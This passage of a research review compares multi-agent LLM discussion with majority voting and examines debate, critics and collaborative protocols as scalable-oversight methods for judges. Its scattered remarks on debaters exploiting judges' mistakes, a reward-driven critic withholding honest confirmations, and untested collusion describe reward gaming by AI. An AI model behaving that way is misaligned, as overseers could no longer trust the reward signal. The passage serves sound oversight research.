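Du and colleagues compared their discussion with a vote among only three answers, although the discussion produced more. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same prompts and model version on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, using as many answers in the vote as in the discussion. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

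| Answers per problem | Discussion | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No discussion yet | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Accuracy kept improving with additional votes but not with the second round of discussion. Huang and colleagues retested only GSM8K, so we don't know whether extra sampling also explains the larger advantage that Du and colleagues found on arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on arithmetic, using several forms of discussion. Voting used only the copies' first answers, so it took less computation than any of the discussions. Averaged over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of discussion and 76.9% with voting. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4% respectively.

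Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where this discussion scored 76% and the vote 99%. Without that test, discussion averages 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, the vote would still lead by about two points if arithmetic were excluded. For Qwen at least, it is safer to conclude that discussion usually added nothing to the vote than that it did harm.

The largest comparison is *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026). It used 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, because the strongest models already solve nearly all such questions. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, giving nine answers, and the control was a majority vote of nine independent answers. In another condition, each copy also had to play a different character.

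| Task | One answer | Nine votes | Discussion | Discussion in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that are correct) | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| Average of the first four | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 81.9% |

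Discussion clearly beats a single answer on three of the first four tasks, but it differs clearly from voting on only one of the four, CommonsenseQA, where voting wins. The biography row is harder to interpret because the researchers had to pool claims from nine biographies instead of counting votes.

Giving each method nine answers also doesn't quite equalise compute, because models in a discussion have to read one another's work. Ferreira and colleagues found that both methods generated about the same amount of text, but discussion processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

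The study also found an error that may have made discussion look worse in other experiments. Some models write such long solutions that after a few rounds the transcript exceeds the length the software allows. The models then return empty answers, which count as wrong. In the study's own data, discussion first appeared to be 1.84 points worse than voting. Rerunning the affected cases with a higher limit reduced the difference to 0.06 points.

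### Why reading other answers may add so little

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which each copy treats the other answers as votes. A copy's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose it holds seven balls for the correct answer and three for a wrong one, so it gives the correct answer 70% of the time. It then reads an answer from an identical copy and adds a ball for that answer. With probability 0.7, its belief in the correct answer rises to 8/11, and with probability 0.3 it falls to 7/11. On average, the new belief is

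0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7,

exactly what it was before. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale. The theorem requires the other copies to believe in the correct answer, on average, as strongly as the copy that reads them. One discussion may then move towards the truth and another away from it, but on average reading makes the copies no more accurate, and any improvement has to come from the vote.

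The urn model leaves out the reasons given with each answer, which supporters of discussion expect to help. A copy that checks the solution with 560 gems can see the mistake with the emeralds, even if two other copies made it too. If copies did this reliably, their beliefs would move towards the truth and the theorem would no longer apply, so the theorem can't show that discussion must fail. However, Choi and colleagues found that the accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round. Either the copies rarely checked one another's reasoning successfully, or they lost about as many correct answers as they gained.

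They also ran a test in which they used the answer key to lock in each copy's answer as soon as it was correct. On formal logic questions, this raised the accuracy of a five-round discussion from 50.0% to 68.3%, compared with 54.0% for a simple vote. Some of this increase probably comes from giving each copy several guesses at a multiple-choice question. Real discussions have no answer key, but the test suggests that losing correct answers is a large part of the problem.

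### How discussion can lose correct answers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of reading other answers from that of trying again. Ten copies of a model answered each question in three rounds and then voted. In the discussion condition, each copy read the other nine answers between rounds. In the "self-correction" condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read solutions to unrelated problems.

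On 100 difficult MMLU questions, with three runs each, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.3% with a single answer, 60.7% with discussion and 66.7% with self-correction. Copies of the model that read about unrelated problems scored 65.0%. Discussion used almost three times as many tokens as self-correction. With Llama 3.1 8B, the differences between discussion and self-correction were too small to be reliable.

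Ten copies still voted at the end to produce the 66.7%, so it doesn't show that a model improves by rereading its own work. When Huang and colleagues asked a single model to review and revise its answer, without telling it whether the answer was right, accuracy usually fell. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two.

In the discussions among Qwen copies, 85.5% of last-round answers matched the most common answer from the previous round. Some copies would have given that answer anyway, since 81.7% of them also agreed with each other after self-correction. But agreement was higher after discussion, at 90.1%, while accuracy was lower. In 74.3% of cases, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer at the end, so the group often outvoted a correct copy.

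The copies' stated confidence made this worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna listed the other answers from most to least confident, and found that copies were especially likely to follow the first. The Qwen copies reported an average confidence of 95%, but only 60% of them were right. Those that were right reported just 1.4 percentage points more confidence than those that were wrong, so the most confident answer was hardly more likely to be correct than any other.

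Copies with a wrong answer corrected it 18.9% of the time, while copies with a right answer abandoned it 12.9% of the time. But more copies had right answers than wrong ones, so the higher correction rate did not necessarily raise accuracy. If 60 of 100 answers were right, another round at these rates would change about 7.7 right answers to wrong and 7.6 wrong answers to right, leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

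Discussion can do more damage when the models differ in ability. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared majority votes before and after two rounds of discussion. For a team of one Llama 3.1 8B and two copies of the weaker Mistral 7B, discussion reduced accuracy on MMLU from 40.0% to 28.0%. On CommonsenseQA, all ten teams did worse after discussion, although some of the drops were within the margin of error. These losses occurred even though discussion used more compute than the initial vote, which needed only three answers.

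Du and colleagues had already noticed that their copies tended to agree with each other, and suspected this was partly due to training on human feedback. When they worded the prompt so that copies kept their own solutions for longer, the discussions lasted longer and ended in better answers. They also saw copies confidently agree on a wrong answer.

### When discussion helps

Discussion has more to offer when the models start from different answers. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, used questions that require several facts to be combined. They compared a vote of three answers with a discussion in which two copies criticised and revised each other's answers before another call to the model gave the verdict. Both methods could generate up to 960 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results depended on how far the three independent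 answers agreed:

| The three independent answers | Questions | Vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 51% |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 40% |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 35% |

When all three answers differ, there is no majority, so almost any additional work could help. The discussion used several times as many tokens as the vote under the same limit, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether nine votes would have done as well. A second model, Ministral 3 8B, improved only from 19% to 25% on such questions, and did slightly better overall with voting than with discussion.

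Discussion also corrected some mistakes that more voting would probably have missed. Llama got 47 questions right through discussion but wrong by voting, and on 17 of these, all three independent answers had the same mistake. But discussion also led Llama to a wrong answer on 18 questions where all three independent answers were correct.

Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of different models were better at correcting mistakes than teams of copies of one model. When the majority was wrong after the first round, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. This may be partly because different models agree less often, so their wrong majorities are weaker. Across all teams, helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one.

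After discussion, 80 mixed teams of three models averaged 88.4% accuracy, while nine votes from the same models averaged 89.4%. Combining different models helped the teams, but voting made slightly better use of the mix and took less computation. With teams of four models, the two methods did about equally well. Extra votes can also overturn wrong majorities. If independent answers are right 70% of the time, going from three votes to nine reduces the error rate from 21.6% to 9.9%.

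Some mixed teams do gain from discussion. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a team of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on GSM8K. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% and 93.2%, so anyone who knew it was the strongest model would have done better to use it alone.

Giving copies of the same model different roles works less well than using different models. With roles such as doctor and psychologist, Choi and colleagues' best discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for a vote among the same copies. On GSM8K, voting scored almost five points higher than discussion. Ferreira and colleagues used more extreme characters, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and these lowered accuracy. Three nearly identical characters lowered it more than three very different ones, so the loss came from playing a character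 rather than from the variety.

### Gains that last through training

Extra sampling explains much of the improvement from discussion at the time of answering, at least for the small and older models in these studies. It can't explain in the same way why accuracy might hold up during training against an opponent, as it did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They scored the trained model's own answers, with no vote or discussion that could have raised the result.

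Comparisons of training methods should account for compute, because a trainer could use the time it takes to generate a critic's objections to collect more verdicts from the judge instead. More verdicts would reduce random errors in the reward, but not systematic ones. If a judge accepts a wrong solution 60% of the time because it sounds authoritative, averaging more verdicts gives a steadier reward of about 0.6, and training still reinforces the authoritative tone. The judge needs new information to lower that reward, such as an objection that identifies the mistake. Either an opponent or a cooperative partner could provide it.

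## When does a debate help the judge find the truth?

Rewarding a model for winning debates can teach it good reasoning only if the correct side usually wins. Researchers test this by holding debates about questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right. In most of these experiments the debaters had not been trained to win, so the results show how reliable the judge is before training gives debaters a reason to exploit the judge's mistakes.

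A debate can give a judge facts it couldn't see, another party's opinion of the answer, and an exchange in which the two sides reply to each other. Many experiments provide all three at once. It matters which one helps, because a single critic could supply facts or an opinion without a debate.

### Facts the judge cannot see

The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write a convincing case for the correct answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them, although passages that people had picked out of the text did help. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*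 (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the text from the judge and letting debaters reveal quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. With debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without it. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and this result encouraged later work on training debaters to win.

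Both comparisons favour debate. A judge who can't see the story and hears no arguments has little to go on, so almost any genuine quotation will help. A consultant also supplies quotations, but in these experiments it defends the wrong answer half of the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it did so whether the consultant was right or wrong, it would accept 45 of 50 correct answers and reject 5 of 50 wrong ones, so it would be right half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people using AI systems, like this judge, often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But a model that chooses its own answer may be right much more than half of the time.

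Two years before their training experiment, Kenton and others at Google DeepMind compared debate with consultancy on several kinds of task, including some without a hidden text, using judges of different abilities (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on reading questions with a hidden text but had mixed results on other tasks, so hidden information explains a good part of the early success.

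### A critic that judges better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for conditions under which a critic helps even when the judge can see everything. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the two argued for their positions over two rounds. A less capable model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, which makes this a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy.

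The proposing models could solve between 60% and 74% of the problems, so a judge that accepted everything would have looked fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. For each group, the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in the group, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts them all is right 70% of the time, but it scores 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 10 of the incorrect ones is right 80% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

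The table shows how much debate added to macro-F1, multiplied by 100. The last column, from a review of transcripts, shows how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
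| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Macro-F1 favours judges that reject some solutions over judges that accept them all. In the example above, a judge that tossed a coin would score 0.48, more than the judge that accepted everything, although neither uses any information about the solutions. But this can't explain the gains in the first three rows, where the judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while their rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same. A judge that had only become more likely to reject any solution would have rejected more correct ones too.

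Debate helped when the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was after reading only the solution. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or only 0.7 points better. All the debaters, including those in these two pairings, were better at checking solutions than at producing them. That difference is a common argument for using critics, but it doesn't predict when they help a judge, because the judge may be just as good at checking.

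In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. Elasky and colleagues also had a stronger judge, the same size as the debaters, read the programming transcripts from the first pairing. The consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the debate score stayed at about 0.83 or 0.84, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the lead roughly in half, to 7.3 points. The critic's quality seems to have limited how well the judge could score, and a better judge could get close to that limit without any critic.

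The researchers propose a further condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. The last column fits this, since the gpt-oss judge did much less checking once it had a critic to read. But in both unsuccessful pairings the critic was also no better than the judge, so we can't tell from this experiment which problem was responsible. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't measure how often judges would have caught a critic that was wrong. A judge that copied the critic's verdict would also get the critic's score.

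The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and this helped the judge. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged from the solution alone, it rejected too many correct solutions. Adding the critic's opening position raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 percentage points, and of incorrect ones by 8.5. A critic that earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution has no reason to confirm a correct one. This is why the critic largely stopped confirming correct solutions during the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

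### What the exchange adds

In one variant, the judge read only the solution and the critic's opening position. Where debate helped, the verdicts matched those after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so the rebuttals added almost nothing. Similarly, a second round of arguments did not help readers in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, and Arnesen and colleagues found that one speech per side worked as well as two.

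A second consultant was no substitute for a critic in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. They had another copy of the proposer solve each programming problem and defend its own solution, so that consultancy used about as much computation as debate. This raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which was within the margin of error, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, two separate consultants did bring the judge within two points of debate, but they argued for opposite answers to the same question, so the judge heard a case against each answer. An objection gives the judge a reason to doubt a solution even if nobody replies to it, whereas a confident defence of a different solution does not.

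The best-of-N experiments by Arcadia Alignment had more varied results. When the researchers selected programming solutions by the judge's approval alone, stronger selection raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the loss of accuracy. Adding a rebuttal too raised accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. To check whether longer transcripts explained these gains, the researchers let the proposer think for as many tokens as the critique and rebuttal had used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking was more useful on proofs.

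A follow-up comment under the post helps explain why selecting the most damaging critiques made so little difference. With extra critiques, a trainer can either average the judge's scores over many ordinary ones, which makes each solution's score less noisy, or select the one that lowers the score most. Averaging had a large effect and accounted for most of the benefit in these experiments. Selecting the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

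One of the published transcripts shows what may make a critique stronger. The problem asks for the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with *N* branches of length *M*. The proposed solution uses the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which its author guessed from a single worked example. One critique tests *N* = 2 and *M* = 1 and calculates 6, which matches the formula. After reading it, the judge gives the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique calculates 4 for the same case and concludes that the formula is wrong, and the judge's confidence in the solution falls to zero.

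Arcadia Alignment presents this as a critic successfully computing a counterexample, but the winning critique got the number wrong. The right answer is 5, because the walk starts in the middle of three points in a line, reaches one end in one step, returns in another, and then needs three more steps on average to reach the other end. The formula is also wrong, so the judge was right to reject the solution. The judge had to answer with a single word and could not work through the calculation first. A reward based on its verdict would have correctly penalised the solution but also rewarded the critic for faulty arithmetic.

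### Judges with beliefs of their own

The human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues began each debate with no strong opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who already held a belief about the subject, and about half of them were right. The experiments with people had 507 participants and covered ten specific questions about each of ten little-known scientific and technological developments.

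A participant might believe, for example, that supersonic aircraft have never existed, and be asked whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for them or only supported exploratory research. The participant chose an answer, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and answered again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each arguing an assigned side in three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters could not consult any hidden text, but they probably knew far more about the subject than the participants.

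The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) before debates to 57.6% (53 of 92) after them. In consultancy, where the participant questioned a single model, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the low starting point makes it less impressive. If all 92 people had replaced their first answers with coin tosses, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. People guessing at random would get 53 or more of 92 questions right about 9% of the time. The consultancy group started at roughly 50%, so switching to random guesses would not have helped it in the same way.

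Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carried over to a related question. After the debate on 1970s policy, they asked other participants whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Of these, 58.4% answered correctly, almost the same as on the debated question, and the researchers suggest that the benefit transfers. However, the 95% confidence interval is 49% to 67%, so the result is compatible with guessing. True accuracy could also be as much as 13 points higher on the debated question. The test is still a relevant one, since a judge who has understood an argument should be able to use it elsewhere.

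The next table compares people with models that had received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
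| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title refers to changes in accuracy, not final accuracy. Every model in the table except Gemma gave more correct answers after the debate than people did, and most had little room to improve because they probably already knew the facts. The debate gave people information they lacked, as quotations do when the text is hidden. Carro and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the difference. They also suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge. In their data, debate harmed both Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debaters in ability, and the much weaker Gemma, but this idea doesn't explain why people benefited.

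The researchers created models with false beliefs by instructing them what to believe about the general subject. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4's answers further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy to 75% with a true belief and raising it to 21% with a false one. Debate did correct some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, raising its accuracy with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Some of these results may therefore measure how a model resolves conflicting instructions rather than how it weighs evidence.

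### Panels of judges

A trainer who distrusts a single judge could use several. Among human judges, a majority vote raised group accuracy from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them, and a vote weighted by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are larger than those individuals made, partly because the groups started lower, since a vote amplifies mistakes when most members are wrong. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from individual answers they had already collected, 61.3% of which were correct, so a majority vote added only about one percentage point. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

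Confidence was more informative. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75.0% of the time. This threshold was met in 27.6% of cases, so a trainer who used only those would need to collect almost four times as many judgments.

For the model judges, which all had assigned beliefs, increasing the panel from three to seven made no significant difference. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer during discussion as one in the majority. In panels of three, minority judges with the correct belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring a consensus made this worse and lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

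Mixed panels of seven judges did benefit from discussion. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to adopt a correct answer than to abandon one. The researchers varied both the underlying models and the demographic characters the judges played, so the improvement could come from either. They didn't test whether mixed panels would have done as well by voting without discussion.

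### Rewards built on verdicts

The incentive to be correct depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than incorrect ones, as it does for Wells and colleagues' generator. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful acceptance the more serious error because it reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. This is true of methods that learn only from accepted answers, but when training compares several solutions to the same problem, as in the DeepMind experiment, both errors reduce the incentive equally. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, a difference of 40 points. Accepting only 30% of incorrect solutions would raise the difference to 50 points, and so would accepting 90% of correct ones. A critic can therefore help as much by persuading the judge to accept correct solutions as by exposing incorrect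 ones.

The same logic applies to the two answers when debaters have assigned sides. With the human judges in the October study, the debater on the correct side won 57.6% of the time. That is a real but weak incentive, and a trainer would need many verdicts to distinguish that win rate from chance. With the Claude judges that had a false belief, the wrong answer won about 92% of debates. A debater that could choose its side would soon learn to defend whatever such a judge already believes.

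Better debaters don't necessarily solve this problem. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), two equally capable models debated questions about common misconceptions. Making the debaters more capable hardly changed the outcome, while a more capable judge reached more correct verdicts. The researchers find this encouraging because it suggests that very persuasive debaters need not overwhelm a good judge. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. The hidden text in their study may explain the difference, because a skilful debater can find the decisive passage and give the judge evidence that no amount of judging ability could replace. The 2025 experiment assumes that the debaters oppose each other and doesn't test what happens if they collude.

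A trainer can also use debates without rewarding the debaters for winning. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) started with a strong model that they treated as untrustworthy and a weak model that had to supervise it. The strong model argued both sides of each example. The weak model trained on correct labels with these arguments as extra context, then labelled examples for the strong model to train on. Lang and colleagues report that this improved the strong model on a standard set of language tasks, and that combining several weak models made better use of long arguments. The weak model needs correct labels at the start, but by training on them it learns to pick out reliable information from the arguments, a skill that the judge in debate training is often assumed to have already.

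Before using debate as a reward, a developer could test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues recommend such an audit, which requires questions with known answers. The developer would have to repeat it during training, since a critic rewarded for persuasion may stop giving honest assessments.

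## Do judges do better when the models collaborate?

A debater rewarded for winning may leave out evidence against its side or distort what the other side said. Researchers who favour collaboration would therefore stop asking the models to win. Partners with no side to defend can identify where they disagree, check that point and admit a mistake.

One debate published by Jiang and colleagues illustrates the problem. The question asks for an intermediate step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4 answers 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answers 6, from 3 + 3, but never finds a way to reach 24 from there. In the fourth round, it concedes that Claude's solution is valid, but it keeps defending 6 because the rules don't let it change its answer. The judge chose correctly, but might have missed a less obvious error.

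### Resolving a disagreement

Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative called disagreement resolution. It borrows from mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. Two models, the consultants, first answer a multiple-choice question separately. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every specific conflict and identifies the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning in a few steps and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. This continues until they agree, for up to five turns.

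A weaker model then gives the verdict. It is instructed to look for logical consistency instead of relying on its knowledge of the subject, and it may reject an answer that both consultants agree on. In the comparison debates, the same consultants defended their original answers for five rounds. In double consultancy, each made its case without seeing the other's.

The experiment used two pairs of consultants, with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B as judges. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in more than 100 subjects). The researchers kept only questions that exactly one of the two consultants had answered correctly, 620 in total across both pairs. The table shows average accuracy on these questions.

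| Consultants | Judge alone | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution | Stronger consultant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and in ten of the twelve combinations of consultants, judge and benchmark. But because exactly one consultant is right on every question, a judge that picked between them at random would score 50%, slightly more than judges scored with debate. A judge that always trusted the stronger consultant would have scored 64.6%, more than judges scored with either protocol.

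That last shortcut requires knowing which consultant is stronger, so the researchers also removed questions at random until each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then won in eleven of twelve combinations. Its average score was 58.8%, against 42.4% for debate. The collaboration therefore produced some real information, although the first pair still scored only about 35% on Humanity's Last Exam.

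### A weak debate baseline

Debate was a weak baseline in this experiment. It did worse than double consultancy, whereas Arnesen and colleagues found it did slightly better. In one of the balanced tests, the judge was right after only 24.2% of debates. Guessing between the two sides would have been right about 50% of the time, so the judge must often have found the wrong side more convincing or chosen an answer that neither side defended.

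Jiang and colleagues followed the debate format of Khan and colleagues, but left out the step of generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. Jiang and colleagues also limited debaters to 800 tokens per turn, including private reasoning. They mention no such limit for disagreement resolution, and this difference could matter for a model like Kimi K2 Thinking that reasons at length.

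The judges were also very weak. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict, while weaker judges find it easier to check an agreed answer.

The judge appears to have checked little. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The accuracy of disagreement resolution therefore depends almost entirely on whether the consultants' joint answer was correct.

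That accuracy depends on whether the consultants give up wrong answers more readily than correct ones. The next table shows how often they changed their answers during the exchange, as calculated from the published frequencies of each kind of decision.

| Consultant | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
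| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time, whether the original was right or wrong. Claude was only slightly better at changing wrong answers and keeping right ones. Kimi was much better at this, which probably explains why the second pair gained most from collaborating.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate if the judge is weak enough and the consultants' confidence is accurate. They measure this accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. According to the proof, both consultants end with the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 8*β*, where *β* is the worse of their two scores, so nothing is guaranteed once *β* reaches 0.125.

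The models in the experiment were not accurate enough for the guarantee to apply. The researchers count "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75, so a consultant that always reports high confidence scores 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong. Its average score over all its decisions was about 0.27.

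### Looking for errors together

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of exchange. In its mathematical model, competitive debaters try to maximise the probability that the judge chooses their side, consensus-seeking models try to agree, and collaborative models try to maximise the information their messages add about the correct answer.

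Let *R* be the lowest error rate that a perfectly rational judge can reach by reading only the models' initial answers and reasoning. If *V* is the judge's error rate after the exchange, their main results are

*V*(competitive) = *R* and *V*(collaborative) ≤ *R*.

The first result relies on cheap talk, the game theory term for statements that players can make without effort or penalty. If the debater on the wrong side can say "I checked every step" as easily as the debater on the right side, the judge learns nothing from it. There is then an equilibrium in which the arguments carry no information and the judge can do no better than ignore them, so its error rate stays at *R*.

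This assumes that an argument affects the judge the same way whether it is true or false. But in the prime-counting game, the judge can check that 15 is not prime. The proposition leaves out such checking, the main reason to expect debate to work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found informative debates, and say their result shows only that competition alone doesn't guarantee them.

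The comparison's definitions also favour collaboration, because they use the worst equilibrium for competition and the best for the other two protocols. The partners also have the right goal by assumption, as in the theory by Lechner and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues tested their protocol, ColMAD, by having models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers to three tasks: writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question could be answered. If two models disagreed about whether an answer contained a mistake, each had to defend its own verdict, but both were told to seek the truth together. Each had to propose two to four tests that could settle the disagreement, apply them to both sides, acknowledge the other model's best point, and name a possible weakness in its own argument. Software checked whether quotations were genuine. One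 of the two models then served as the judge.

In the main comparison, ColMAD scored higher on average than competitive debate for all six pairs of models. Over ten repeated runs with four of the pairs, it led by 12 to 37 points. Its lead over consensus-seeking discussion was only 0.6 to 2.6 points. When two similarly capable models collaborated, they beat the better of the two working alone by about two points. But two copies of GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than one copy alone, so the gains seem to depend on combining different models, whereas debate training normally uses copies of the same model.

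### What the error-detection score rewards

These scores are F2 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

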